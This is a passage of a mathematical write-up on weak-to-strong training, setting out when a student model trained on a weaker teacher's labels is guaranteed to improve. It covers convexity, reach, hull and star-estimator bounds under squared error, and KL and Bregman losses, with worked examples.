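According to *Introduction to Nonsmooth Analysis and Optimization* (2020), Fejér showed in 1922 that for every point outside the convex hull of a set in the plane, and only for those points, there is another point closer to every member of the set. The teacher in the two-function class is outside the hull, and the midpoint is closer than the teacher to both possible targets, but the student can't reach it because it isn't in *V*. A cosine teacher with an amplitude above one is also outside the hull, but there the ordinary student in *V* satisfies the misfit-gain inequality for every phase of the target.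 So a non-convex class can have a complete guarantee for some teachers, though not for all of them.

Convexity alone does not guarantee a gain under other training rules either. Ridge regression fits a linear head with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks its predictions. If the teacher is perfect, the shrunken student is worse than the teacher, even though the class of linear heads is convex. Li and Cai show that, for rules whose output depends linearly on the labels, the student error splits into three terms: the rule's error on correct labels, the part of the teacher's error that the rule passes on, and an interaction between the two. The interaction term vanishes for every target and every teacher only if the rule is an exact projection onto a linear subspace.

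### Ties and Motzkin's theorem

The tie in the two-function example is also typical of non-convex classes. A set in a finite-dimensional Euclidean space is convex if every point of the space has exactly one nearest member in the set. This result is Motzkin's theorem, sometimes called the Bunt–Motzkin theorem. *Proximinal and Cebysev Sets in Normed Linear Spaces* (2009) credits L. N. H. Bunt with a proof in 1934.

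If the data distribution has finitely many possible inputs, the functions on those inputs form a finite-dimensional space of this kind. Any closed class *V* that is not convex therefore has a teacher with at least two nearest members, *a* and *b*. Suppose that the target is *a* and the student is *b*. The misfit and the weak error are equal, and the student error is ‖a − b‖². This gives

gain = misfit − ‖a − b‖²

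so the misfit-gain inequality fails by the squared distance between the tied functions. In the class with two constants, the tied teacher is 0.995. In the class of cosines, it is the zero function, which is at a squared distance of 1/2 from every member of *V*.

A tie also makes the student sensitive to small changes in the teacher. In the class with two constants, a teacher that outputs 0.99 produces the student 0, and a teacher that outputs 1 produces the student 1.99. *Proximality and Chebyshev sets* (2007) includes the general result that a closed set in a Hilbert space is convex exactly when projection onto it never increases the distance between two points. In weak-to-strong training, the condition is that two students are never further apart than their teachers. The converse proved above assumes less, since it compares *w* only with a teacher equal to the target, whose student is the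 target itself.

Continuous data usually require an infinite-dimensional function space, where the question about ties is harder. In 1961, Victor Klee asked whether every set with unique nearest points in a Hilbert space must be convex. *Applications of Convex Analysis within Mathematics* (2013) proves that it must if the set is weakly closed or the projection onto it is continuous. A network's set of functions is compact, and therefore weakly closed, if its weights stay in a closed and bounded range and its outputs vary continuously with the weights in squared distance. *Chebyshev Sets* (Fletcher and Moors, 2014) constructs a non-convex set with unique nearest points in an inner product space. Such examples do not settle Klee's question if the space is incomplete, meaning it lacks some limits that a Hilbert space must contain.

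The converse of Theorem 1 does not depend on the answer. Its assumption that the student is never worse than its teacher is stronger than assuming the nearest point is unique, and the half-space argument works in any number of dimensions.

### What the converse does not show

The converse rules out a guarantee that holds for every teacher and target, but it does not show that failures are common. In the class of cosines, for example, the student will usually improve if real teachers mostly get the phase right and the amplitude wrong.

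Charikar and colleagues tested three non-convex classes in synthetic experiments by adding a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the linear head. The gain still followed the misfit closely. This is compatible with the converse, because their teachers had learned from correct labels on randomly generated tasks, whereas the teachers in the constructions above were chosen to make the guarantee fail.

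One bound in *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), which analyses a related student–teacher method, also needs convexity only along a single segment, the one joining the estimate and the target.

Xu and colleagues state misfit-based inequalities that need neither convexity nor realizability. These inequalities do not contradict the converse, because they concern the expected misfit and do not guarantee that every student beats its teacher. Xu and colleagues' sufficient condition for improvement is that the student approaches a particular average over teachers, which they call its posterior mean teacher.

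## How much non-convexity can the squared-loss guarantee tolerate?

Every non-convex class has some teacher and target for which the student gets worse, by an amount that depends on the class and the teacher. One bound on this amount uses how sharply *V* curves, and another uses how much better an average of several members of *V* would fit the weak labels. The star estimator, a different training rule, has a loose bound that holds for any class. The underlying geometry is already published, but the weak-to-strong bounds are derived here from the identity gain = misfit − 2c, where *c* is the cross term E[(w − s)(g − s)].

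### Curvature

The *reach* of *V* is the largest distance *R* such that every function less than *R* away from *V* has exactly one nearest member in *V*. Herbert Federer introduced the idea in 1959, and sets with positive reach are also called *prox-regular*. The reach is infinite exactly when the set is closed and convex (Rataj and Zajíček, 2016, *On the structure of sets with positive reach*). It is small if the set bends sharply or if two separate parts come close together. A circle's reach is its radius, and the reach of a pair of points is half the distance between them.

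Federer proved that in a set with reach *R*,

c ≤ ‖w − s‖ · ‖g − s‖² / (2R)

The argument is short when the teacher is closer to *V* than *R*:

1. Move the teacher directly away from *s* until its distance from *s* is *R*, and call the result w′. The student *s* is still a nearest member of *V*. Recupero and Stra (2025), in *Excess-continuous prox-regular sweeping processes*, use this property as their definition of prox-regularity. They work in Hilbert spaces, which include the space of functions with finite mean square under a data distribution.
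2. The target is in *V*, so it is no closer to w′ than *s* is, and ‖w′ − g‖² ≥ R².
3. Expanding the left side gives R² − 2Rc/‖w − s‖ + ‖g − s‖² ≥ R², which rearranges to the inequality.

Substituting this into the identity gives, whenever √misfit is less than *R*,

**student error ≤ (weak error − misfit) / (1 − √misfit/R)**

The bound reduces to Theorem 1 when the reach *R* is infinite. A finite reach loosens it by a factor that depends on the teacher's distance from the class relative to *R*. For example, if the weak error is 0.04R² and the misfit is 0.02R², the bound is 0.0233R², compared with 0.02R² for a convex class.

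The bound guarantees that the student is no worse than its teacher if √misfit ≥ weak error/R, or equivalently, if the misfit is at least a fraction (weak error)/R² of the weak error. In the example above, that fraction is 4%. It grows with the weak error and reaches 100% when the weak error equals R², so the guarantee is much easier to obtain with accurate teachers.

The class of cosines from the previous section is a circle with R = 1/√2. The teacher with the wrong phase had a weak error of 0.45 and a misfit of 0.405, so √misfit/R is 0.9 and the bound is 0.045/0.1 = 0.45, which equals the student's error. The bound is exact for every phase because Federer's inequality holds with equality when all the members lie on a circle and the teacher is inside it.

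Positive reach also replaces the second use of convexity, in the proof of Theorem 2. Let *ŝ* be a student in *V* that fits a finite sample of weak labels. Putting *ŝ* in the place of *g* gives

‖ŝ − s‖² ≤ (‖ŝ − w‖² − ‖s − w‖²) / (1 − √misfit/R)

so a student that nearly minimises the misfit is still close to the exact minimiser *s*. Small changes in the teacher have a limited effect too. A result that Garrido and Vilches (2026), in *Integral Formulations and a Brézis-Ekeland-Nayroles-Type Principle for Prox-Regular Sweeping Processes*, restate implies that if two teachers are both within 0.9R of *V*, their students are at most ten times as far apart as the teachers are. At 0.5R the factor is two.

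### Curvature near the student

A single point in the class can make the reach of the whole class zero, even if the student is nowhere near that point. The two crossing lines used earlier have zero reach because some points arbitrarily close to the crossing are equally far from both lines.

The derivation above needs only that *s* remain the nearest member as the teacher moves away from it. Barber and Ha (2017), in *Gradient descent with nonconvex constraints*, define a *local concavity coefficient* that measures this at each point of a set. In Euclidean distance it corresponds to 1/(2R), where *R* can vary from point to point. They prove that several ways of measuring non-convexity give the same coefficient. One of them measures how quickly a weighted average of two members leaves the set, and the proof of Theorem 1 fails because such an average can leave the set.

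For the crossing lines, the local *R* is about 0.41 times the distance from the crossing. For the teacher (0.9, 0.8), the student is (0.85, 0.85), where *R* is about 0.50. If the target is (1, 0), the bound on the student's error is 0.752, and the actual error is 0.745.

Low-rank matrices are a more practical example. Suppose the student is a network with one hidden layer of *r* units and no nonlinearity, so it can compute any linear map of rank at most *r*. If the input features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the squared distance between two linear maps, summed over the outputs, is the sum of the squared differences between their matrix entries. Barber and Ha show that the global coefficient of this class is infinite, which means zero reach, but that the local coefficient is finite at every matrix of rank exactly *r*.

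If the teacher is also a linear map, the student keeps the *r* largest singular values of the teacher's matrix (the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions) and drops the rest. Let σᵣ be the smallest value it keeps and σᵣ₊₁ the largest it drops. Barber and Ha's coefficient then gives

student error ≤ (weak error − misfit) / (1 − σᵣ₊₁/σᵣ)

If the first dropped value is a tenth of the last kept one, the bound is only 11% looser than in the convex case. If the two are nearly equal, the bound is useless, because a small change in the teacher could change which direction the student keeps.

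A similar bound is possible without knowing *R*. Replace the weak labels by s + k(w − s), which multiplies the student's disagreement with its teacher by a factor *k* greater than one. If *s* is still the best fit in *V*, the same derivation gives

student error ≤ (weak error − misfit) / (1 − 1/k)

This is 1.25 times the convex bound for k = 5 and twice the bound for k = 2. Training a new student from scratch on the exaggerated labels tests the condition without requiring correct labels. If the new student fits the exaggerated labels better than *s* does, k is too large. Otherwise, the result only suggests that the condition holds, because the optimiser may have missed a better fit.

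### Distance from the convex hull

The second measure compares the student with a student trained over the convex hull of *V*. Let *p* be the function in the hull nearest to the teacher, or in the closure of the hull if necessary. Define

τ² = ‖s − w‖² − ‖p − w‖²

This is the reduction in misfit that averaging makes possible. If *V* is closed and convex, τ is zero.

The hull is convex and contains both *g* and *s*, so the convex inequality applies to it twice:

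1. With *g* as the target, it gives ‖p − g‖² ≤ ‖w − g‖² − ‖p − w‖². The averaged student therefore satisfies the misfit-gain inequality.
2. With *s* in the place of the target, it gives ‖s − p‖² ≤ τ². The ordinary student is therefore close to the averaged one if their misfits are similar.
3. By the triangle inequality, the distance from *s* to *g* is at most √(weak error − hull misfit) + τ, where the hull misfit is ‖p − w‖².

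Squaring the last line gives

student error ≤ (√(weak error − hull misfit) + τ)²

and, in a simpler but slightly looser form,

**student error ≤ weak error − misfit + 2τ√(weak error) + 2τ²**

The sharper form implies that the student is no worse than its teacher if misfit ≥ 2τ√(weak error). For this condition to hold, averaging can remove at most a fraction (misfit)/(4 × weak error) of the misfit, which is 12.5% when the misfit is half the weak error.

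The bound depends on τ as well as τ², so even a small reduction in misfit from averaging loosens the bound noticeably. Suppose the weak error is 0.2, the student's misfit is 0.1 and the averaged student's misfit is 0.099. Averaging removes only 1% of the misfit, but τ is about 0.032, and the bound on the student error rises from 0.1 to 0.122.

One can estimate τ² without correct labels by training an ordinary student and an averaged student on the same weak labels and comparing their misfits on fresh inputs. Using the bound still requires an estimate of the weak error, or at least an upper limit on it.

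The ordinary student does not have to be the exact minimiser over *V*, because the derivation only requires it to be in the hull. If training stops early or gets stuck, the extra misfit adds to τ². Failing to optimise the averaged student is more serious, because it makes τ² look too small. Averaging only *k* members can have the same effect, since the best such average may fit worse than the best function in the full hull. For averaged classifiers, Mulgund and Pabbaraju bound the resulting error by a term of order 1/√*k*. Sampling error can also distort τ. If the true τ² is zero, an error of 0.0001 in the difference between the misfits makes τ appear to be 0.01.

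The two measures can give very different results, as the next table shows for the earlier examples. For the crossing lines, it uses the local value of *R*. The last column is the earlier bound (√misfit + √weak error)², which follows from the triangle inequality and needs no assumption about *V*.

| Example | Student error | Curvature bound | Hull bound | Bound for any *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two functions | 0.5 | none | 0.5 | 2 |
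| Two constants | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Cosines, phase error 57° | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Crossing lines, target (1, 0) | 0.745 | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.769 |

In the two-function example, the hull bound is exact, but curvature gives no bound because the teacher is further from the class than *R*. For the cosines, the hull contains the teacher, so τ² equals the ordinary student's whole misfit and the hull bound is no better than the bound for an arbitrary class.

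Any convex set that contains both the student and the target could replace the hull in the derivation. A smaller set would usually fit the teacher less well, which reduces τ. But without correct labels, it is hard to know whether a smaller set contains the target.

### Refitting along segments

The star estimator finds the best fit in *V*, then fits again over all the segments joining this first fit to other members of *V*. Audibert introduced it for finite classes, and Liang and colleagues extended the analysis to arbitrary classes.

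Its purpose was to learn quickly from a finite sample. *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) explains that, for a finite class, a method that always returns a member of the class can have an excess loss of order n^(−1/2), while the best possible rate is of order 1/n. Fitting over the whole convex hull can be just as slow. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) cites a case with about √n functions in which the hull fit also has an excess loss of at least order n^(−1/2). The segments form a set between the class and its hull, and its intermediate size avoids both slow rates.

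The factor of 18 in the earlier bound on the star student's error comes from Liang and colleagues' inequality. Their proof loses a factor of two at its last step, and a more direct argument avoids that loss. Let *f* be the first fit, *s* the star student, *r* the distance from *f* to *g*, L² the reduction in misfit from *f* to *s*, and a = E[(w − f)(g − f)].

1. The star student is the point nearest to *w* on a segment that starts at *f*. The line from *s* to *w* meets this segment at a right angle, so ‖s − f‖ = L, and *s* is at most L + r from the target.
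2. Expanding the squares gives weak error − misfit = L² − 2a + r².
3. The target fits the weak labels no better than *f*, so 2a ≤ r². No point on the segment from *f* to *g* fits them better than *s*, so a ≤ rL.
4. It follows that weak error − misfit is at least L² and at least (r − L)². One of these is always at least (L + r)²/9: the first if r ≤ 2L, and the second if r ≥ 2L.

For any class that contains the target, therefore,

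**student error ≤ 9 × (weak error − misfit)**

If the refit uses a finite sample, all three quantities are averages over the training inputs, as in the original inequality. The factor of 9 cannot be improved in general. For example, suppose three functions lie 20 degrees apart on a circle centred on the teacher. If the first fit is the middle function, the target is one of its neighbours, and the refit moves towards the other, the factor is 8.76. The factor approaches 9 as the spacing shrinks.

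The new bound guarantees the student is no worse than its teacher if the misfit is at least 8/9 of the weak error. It is tighter than the bound for an arbitrary class once the misfit exceeds 64% of the weak error. A misfit this large means the strong class can reproduce very little of the teacher's error, as when the labels are mostly random noise. The star student also fits the weak labels at least as well as the ordinary student, so its misfit is no larger, which can make the condition harder to meet.

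The star student can still be worse than its teacher. Suppose the class has three members, whose outputs on two inputs are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the teacher is just off the origin, closest to (1, 0) and next closest to (0, 1). The first fit is (1, 0), and the refit is about (0.5, 0.5). In squared distance in the plane, the teacher's error is about 1 and the misfit is about 0.5. If the target is (0, −1), the star student's error is about 2.5, which is worse than the ordinary student's error of 2. If the target is (0, 1), the star student's error is about 0.5, so it beats both the teacher and the ordinary student.

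The procedure is practical for neural networks. Zinchenko and Lishudi (2022), in *Star algorithm for NN ensembling*, trained several networks separately, froze them, and then trained one more network jointly with the weights used to average all of them. On a small Boston house-price dataset, with five frozen networks, the mean squared test error was 9.65, compared with 10.17 for an ordinary average of separately trained networks and 12.12 for one large network of the same design. The reported spreads over five runs were 0.6 to 1.6, so the advantage over ordinary averaging may be due to chance. These networks learned from correct labels, so the results don't show how a star student would handle a weak teacher's systematic errors.

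### Do neural networks satisfy either condition?

Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, study the set of functions that a network of fixed size can compute when all its weights can vary. They prove that this set is not convex for any of the usual activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. More generally, if the activation function is reasonably smooth, the set can be convex only if the activation function is a polynomial.

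The reach of such a class is zero. Scaling the output layer can multiply a network's function by any constant, so multiplying every function in the class by ten leaves the class unchanged, but it also multiplies the reach by ten. The reach must therefore be zero or infinite, and an infinite reach would make the class convex.

The hull measure fails for these classes too. Petersen and colleagues call a set *ε-convex* if every function in its hull is within ε of some member, where distance is the largest difference over inputs. They show that, unless the class already approximates every continuous function, neither it nor its closure is ε-convex for any finite ε. Scaling explains why, since multiplying a function in the hull by ten also multiplies its distance from the class by ten. Their proof also shows that averages of enough fixed-size networks can approximate any two-layer network, however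 wide, and therefore any continuous function. The hull misfit is then zero for every teacher, and the hull bound reduces to the bound for an arbitrary class.

A best student may not even exist. Petersen and colleagues prove that the set of network functions is not closed in mean squared distance when the inputs have a continuous distribution. Some teachers therefore have no nearest network function, and the weights of better and better fits grow without limit. The proof uses a function that jumps between two values, which networks with continuous activations can approach but never compute. A teacher that gives hard yes-or-no labels can be such a function.

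Bounding the weights guarantees that a best fit exists, but it doesn't generally produce positive reach. A network with bounded weights can still scale its output down, so the bound doesn't change the class near the zero function. On finitely many inputs, Rataj and Zajíček's results imply that the reach can be positive at the zero function only if the multiples of the class's members, together with their limits, form a convex set. Bounding the weights does limit the size of the hull, so a teacher can lie outside it and the hull bound can be informative.

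Theorem 1 still holds for any target about which *V* is star-shaped, which includes every constant function if the networks have an output bias. But in their proof of non-convexity, Petersen and colleagues show that the number of linearly independent targets of this kind is at most the number of weights and biases. For a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden units and one output, the limit is 241, while the whole class contains infinitely many linearly independent functions.

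These results concern the whole class and don't determine the curvature near a particular trained student, which the local bound needs. The low-rank example shows that the local bound can be nearly as good as the convex one even when the reach of the class is zero, but its network is linear. For nonlinear networks, retraining on exaggerated disagreements could at least reveal the cases where the local curvature is too large.

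## Does the requirement change for cross-entropy and other losses?

Theorem 1 is about squared error, but most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy. The theorem's geometric argument extends to a large family of losses that includes cross-entropy, and it still needs a convex class. Unlike squared error, most of these losses are not symmetric, so swapping the student and the teacher inside the loss changes the training problem, the kind of error that is guaranteed to fall, and the coordinates in which the class has to be convex. For classifiers, those coordinates are either the predicted probabilities or the logits, the scores that a softmax or sigmoid turns into probabilities.

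### Losses built from a convex function

Let ψ be a strictly convex, differentiable function. Its tangent at a point *y* lies below the curve everywhere else, and the *Bregman divergence* of ψ is the size of that gap at another point *x*:

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ψ′(y)(x − y)

The divergence is never negative, and is zero only if x = y. For vector outputs, the gradient of ψ replaces the derivative, and the product becomes a dot product. For two functions *a* and *b*, D(a, b) is the divergence between their outputs, averaged over the data distribution.

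With ψ(x) = x², the formula gives x² − y² − 2y(x − y) = (x − y)², which is the squared error. With ψ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), the negative of the entropy, it gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities for a yes-or-no label:

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Logarithms here are natural. The cross-entropy, −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), equals KL(*p*‖*q*) plus the entropy of *p*. When *p* is the true label probability *g*, that entropy is fixed, so a gain in cross-entropy against the truth equals the gain in KL(*g*‖·). When training on weak labels, *p* is the teacher's probability *w*, whose entropy is also fixed, so standard cross-entropy training minimises KL(*w*‖*s*).

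Each divergence has *dual coordinates*, x\* = ψ′(x), which for KL are the logits. The table adapts four examples from Mulgund and Pabbaraju, and σ denotes the sigmoid.

| Loss | ψ(x) | D(x, y) | Dual coordinate x\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | x² | (x − y)² | 2x |
| KL divergence | x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x) | KL(x‖y) | log(x/(1 − x)) |
| Logistic | log(1 + eˣ) | KL(σ(y)‖σ(x)) | σ(x) |
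| Itakura–Saito | −log x | x/y − log(x/y) − 1 | −1/x |

The logistic loss is the KL divergence with logits as inputs and the arguments in the opposite order. Absolute error and a classifier's error rate are not Bregman divergences, so the results below do not apply to them.

### The misfit-gain inequality

The identity behind Theorem 1 has a Bregman version, the *generalised law of cosines*:

D(x, z) = D(x, y) + D(y, z) − ⟨x − y, z\* − y\*⟩

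where ⟨a, b⟩ is the mean of the product of *a* and *b*. Taking x = g, y = s and z = w gives

**gain = misfit − E[(g − s)(w\* − s\*)]**

Here the gain is D(g, w) − D(g, s), and the misfit is D(s, w). For squared error, the dual coordinate is twice the output, so the equation becomes the earlier identity gain = misfit − 2c.

Suppose the student minimises D(s, w) over a convex *V* that contains the target. A small step from *s* towards *g* changes the training loss at the rate −E[(g − s)(w\* − s\*)]. This rate can't be negative at a minimum, so the last term of the identity can only add to the gain. The result is the *generalised Pythagorean inequality*:

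D(g, s) ≤ D(g, w) − D(s, w)

As with squared error, the step needs only the segment from *s* to *g*, so it is enough for *V* to be star-shaped about the target.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju's Theorem 4.1 applies this to weak-to-strong training. Like Theorem 1, it assumes realizability and a convex class of heads. It also requires *sequential consistency*, which means that for any fixed *y*, if D(xₙ, y) tends to zero, then xₙ tends to *y*.

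All outputs must also lie in the interior of the region where ψ is finite, and the main version of the theorem assumes a finite number of possible inputs. Under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any student whose training loss is within δ of the lowest possible value satisfies

D(g, s) ≤ D(g, w) − D(s, w) + ε

The ε disappears for an exact minimiser. The theorem doesn't give a formula for δ, so you can't use it to work out how many weak labels or training steps are enough.

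Corollary 4.2 is the case of binary classification. The teacher, the target and every permitted head must output probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Realizability and convexity remain as conditions, while sequential consistency holds automatically for KL. Writing XE for cross-entropy, the conclusion is

XE(g‖s) ≤ XE(g‖w) − KL(s‖w) + ε

The error on the left is the ordinary test loss of a classifier, but the student has to be trained by minimising KL(s‖w), which has the student's output in the first argument, where standard training puts the weak label. An appendix extends the corollary to any number of classes, with dual coordinates that are the logarithms of the ratios of each class's probability to that of a reference class.

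Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that a lower cross-entropy does not imply higher accuracy. For example, suppose the student can output only constants, the true probability of label 1 is 0.45 on both of two equally likely inputs, and the teacher outputs (0.9, 0.4). Reversed training gives a student that outputs 0.71 on both inputs, and its cross-entropy is about 0.17 lower than the teacher's. But the student predicts label 1 on both inputs, while the teacher predicts it only on the first, so accuracy falls from 50% to 45%.

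### Convex in probabilities or in logits

Corollary 4.2 requires *V* to be convex in probabilities. A linear head followed by a sigmoid or softmax generally fails this condition, as an earlier example showed. But its logits are linear functions of the features, so the class is convex in logits.

This makes a different guarantee possible. Every Bregman divergence satisfies the duality

D(x, y) = D\*(y\*, x\*)

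where D\* is the Bregman divergence of a second convex function, the Legendre dual of ψ. Moving to dual coordinates swaps the arguments. For KL, D\* is the logistic loss in the table. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Standard training minimises KL(w‖s), which equals D\*(s\*, w\*). In logits, the student is in the first argument, where the Pythagorean inequality needs it.
2. If the logits of the members of *V* form a convex set that contains g\*, the inequality gives D\*(g\*, s\*) ≤ D\*(g\*, w\*) − D\*(s\*, w\*).
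3. Translating each term back into probabilities gives

**KL(s‖g) ≤ KL(w‖g) − KL(w‖s)**

This mirror inequality applies to the standard classifier head under the standard training loss if the head can represent the target. It holds with equality if the linear weights are unrestricted.

| | Reversed KL training | Standard cross-entropy training |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | KL(s‖w) | KL(w‖s) |
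| *V* must be convex in | probabilities | logits |
| Error with a guarantee | KL(g‖·) | KL(·‖g) |
| Covers a linear head with softmax | generally no | yes |

For squared error, the two columns are the same because the loss is symmetric and doubling every output does not affect whether a set is convex.

The class of constant predictors illustrates both results because it is convex in both probabilities and logits. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, the teacher outputs w = (0.9, 0.5), and the target is 0.6 on both. Standard training averages the teacher's probabilities and gives s = 0.70, while reversed training averages the teacher's logits and gives s = 0.75.

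| Training | Student | Weak error | Misfit | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, errors as KL(·‖g) | 0.70 | 0.1234 | 0.1017 | 0.0216 |
| Reversed, errors as KL(g‖·) | 0.75 | 0.1657 | 0.1116 | 0.0541 |

In each row, the weak error equals the misfit plus the student error, up to rounding. The two rows measure error differently, so their student errors are not comparable. The standard student's error measured by KL(g‖·) is 0.0226, less than half the reversed student's 0.0541. Reversed training has the guarantee for that measure, but it doesn't always reduce the error more than standard training does.

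### What the mirror guarantee is worth

The mirror inequality measures error as KL(·‖g), which people don't normally want to reduce. If the true label is certain, *g* is 0 or 1, and KL(s‖g) is infinite for any student *s* that gives the wrong label some probability. Softmax models give every label some probability, so the weak error and the student error are both infinite.

Labels of exactly 0 or 1 are also a practical problem when *g* itself is between 0 and 1. A test set usually contains labels drawn from *g*, and the average cross-entropy on those labels is an unbiased estimate of XE(g‖s). The reversed error has no such estimate, because it is infinite on each individual label. Reversed training similarly requires probabilities as weak labels, because KL(s‖w) is infinite if the teacher outputs exactly 0 or 1 and the student does not.

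The two errors can move in opposite directions. The strong representation from the first two-input example maps the inputs to 1 and 2, so the student can output σ(c) and σ(2c) for any slope *c*. Suppose the teacher outputs w = (0.7, 0.4) and the target has slope 2, so g is about (0.881, 0.982). Standard training sets the student's slope to zero, which gives s = (0.5, 0.5).

| Measure | Teacher | Student |
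|---|---|---|
| KL(·‖g) | 0.931 | 0.879 |
| Cross-entropy against g | 0.683 | 0.693 |
| Cross-entropy if both true labels are 1 | 0.636 | 0.693 |

The reversed error falls by 0.051, exactly the misfit, as the mirror inequality predicts, but the ordinary cross-entropy rises. The rise isn't due to a problem in training, since this is logistic regression with a unique minimum and the target is in the class.

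Making the target more certain by raising its slope from 2 to 20 doesn't help. The teacher's reversed error is then about 14.36 and the student's about 14.31. The difference is still 0.051, but that is less than 0.5% of the teacher's error, compared with 5.5% before.

Reversed training also does worse than the teacher in this example. It gives a slope of about 0.007 and a cross-entropy of 0.688, compared with the teacher's 0.683. Corollary 4.2 does not apply because the class is not convex in probabilities.

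### Why no training loss removes the requirement

This is a general limit on such classes. Let the teacher's probabilities be a weighted average of some members v₁, …, v_k of *V*, with weights λ₁, …, λ_k. For any student *s*,

Σ λᵢ KL(vᵢ‖s) = Σ λᵢ KL(vᵢ‖w) + KL(w‖s)

This is the Bregman version of the averaging identity used earlier for squared error. As before, if *V* is not convex in probabilities, the teacher can be an average that lies outside *V*, and any student in *V* is then worse than the teacher for at least one of the targets vᵢ.

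The argument doesn't depend on the training loss, so for the standard classifier head, no rule that turns weak labels into a member of *V* can guarantee, for all teachers and all realizable targets, that ordinary cross-entropy never gets worse. Reversing the KL divergence changes which teachers make the guarantee fail but cannot remove them all. However, standard training minimises the last term of the identity, so it gives the lowest expected cross-entropy if the target is one of the vᵢ, drawn with probabilities λᵢ.

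The same argument in dual coordinates applies to the reversed error KL(·‖g). Whatever the training rule, a guarantee for that error requires *V* to be convex in logits. The choice of error therefore determines the coordinates in which *V* must be convex, but whether a convex class gets the guarantee depends on the training loss.

The result about ties also extends to Bregman divergences. *Bregman distances and Chebyshev sets* (Bauschke, Wang and colleagues, 2009) proves a version of Motzkin's theorem for them, under conditions on ψ. When those conditions hold and a closed class is not convex in the relevant coordinates, some teachers have more than one best student.

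### How bad a failure can be

Suppose there is a single input, with V = {0.5, 0.95}, target g = 0.5 and teacher w = 0.8. Reversed training minimizes the misfit KL(·‖w), which is 0.223 at 0.5 and 0.094 at 0.95, so it yields the student 0.95. The loss against the truth, KL(g‖·), then rises from 0.223 for the teacher to 0.830 for the student. Standard training also yields 0.95, and the error measure used with it, KL(·‖g), rises from 0.193 to 0.495.

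For squared error, realizability alone limited the student's error to four times the teacher's. That proof used the triangle inequality, which KL does not satisfy. Under reversed training, the student's ordinary loss has no such limit. The same example works with any probability *v* between 0.8 and 1 in place of 0.95. Reversed training still selects *v* over the target, because KL(v‖0.8) stays below 0.223. With v = 0.999, the student's loss is 2.76, about twelve times the teacher's, and the loss grows without limit as *v* approaches 1.

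With V = {0.5, 0.999}, standard training picks the target and so has no error. Its loss, KL(0.8‖s), tends to infinity as the student becomes certain, whereas KL(s‖0.8) never exceeds 0.223 for s above 0.8. A student trained with reversed KL can therefore be overconfident with only a small training loss, even though the ordinary cross-entropy on the true labels penalises overconfidence heavily. In a class that is convex in probabilities, the Pythagorean inequality rules this out, because the student could have moved back towards the target.

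A related loss, *reverse cross-entropy*, also swaps the arguments. It equals KL(s‖w) plus the entropy of the student's output. Because that entropy depends on the student, minimising reverse cross-entropy is different from minimising reversed KL. On a single input with no restriction on the student, minimising reversed KL reproduces the teacher's probabilities, while minimising reverse cross-entropy puts all the probability on the teacher's most probable label. Corollary 4.2 does not cover reverse cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues, whose inequalities for both directions average over possible teachers, report that adding reverse cross-entropy to training consistently improved their students. They also find that it is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty than standard cross-entropy. If the teacher gives both labels probability ½, reverse cross-entropy is the same for every student, so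 such labels don't push the student towards uncertainty.

### Other results for KL divergence

The words "forward" and "reverse" don't reliably identify the loss in this literature. Mulgund and Pabbaraju call minimising D(s, w) over *s* a *forward* Bregman projection, but describe the same training loss as the *reverse* KL objective. Checking which argument contains the student is safer.

*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls KL(s‖w) "reverse" and KL(w‖s) "forward". Its misfit-gain results are for regression, with outputs between 0 and 1. It normalises each model's outputs over all inputs, so that the whole function becomes a single probability distribution, and compares these distributions by KL. In classification, by contrast, each input has its own distribution over labels.

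For training on KL(s‖w), they prove

KL(g‖s) ≤ KL(g‖w) − KL(s‖w)

assuming realizability and a class that is convex in its outputs. Linear heads are a natural example in this setting, since no softmax follows them. A second theorem allows a target slightly outside the class and a finite number of weak labels, with error terms that vanish as the target approaches the class and the number of labels grows.

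For training on KL(w‖s), they obtain KL(s‖g) ≤ KL(w‖g) − KL(w‖s), which has the same form as the mirror inequality. But they keep the assumption of convexity in outputs, and as a result they need an extra condition:

∫ (s − w) · (g/s − 1 − log(g/s)) dx ≤ 0

The second factor is never negative, and it is large where the student's output is many times larger or smaller than the target. The condition is therefore more likely to hold if the student's output is below the teacher's there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this in general.

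The proof uses the extra condition to control the difference between two paths from *s* to *g*. The first, s + t(g − s), is straight in the outputs and stays inside *V* because *V* is convex in them. The second, the geometric path s^(1−t)·g^t, is straight in the logarithms of the outputs and gives the inequality directly. The condition would be unnecessary if *V* contained the geometric path, rescaled to remain a probability distribution.

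Their synthetic experiments used linear heads on frozen networks, with 100 tasks and 2,000 inputs for each stage of training. The gain was close to the misfit for both directions of KL, including when the strong network could only approximate the target. The inequality for KL(w‖s) therefore held approximately on these randomly generated tasks, although the theory does not guarantee that the extra condition is met.

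A companion paper, *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), compares the two directions more closely. Its misfit-gain theorems use the same arrangement as Corollary 4.2, in which the student minimises KL(s‖w) and the guarantee is for KL(g‖·). They assume that the class of functions that the model outputs is convex. The paper treats this assumption as equivalent to training a linear head, but the equivalence generally fails if a softmax follows the head, because the outputs are then probabilities. Tuning only the last layer of a standard classifier is therefore not enough to obtain the theorems' guarantee.

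### A bound without convexity

Yao and colleagues also give a bound for classification that needs neither convexity nor realizability. If every predicted probability is at least γ, then

|KL(g‖s) − KL(g‖w)| ≤ C · √KL(w‖s)

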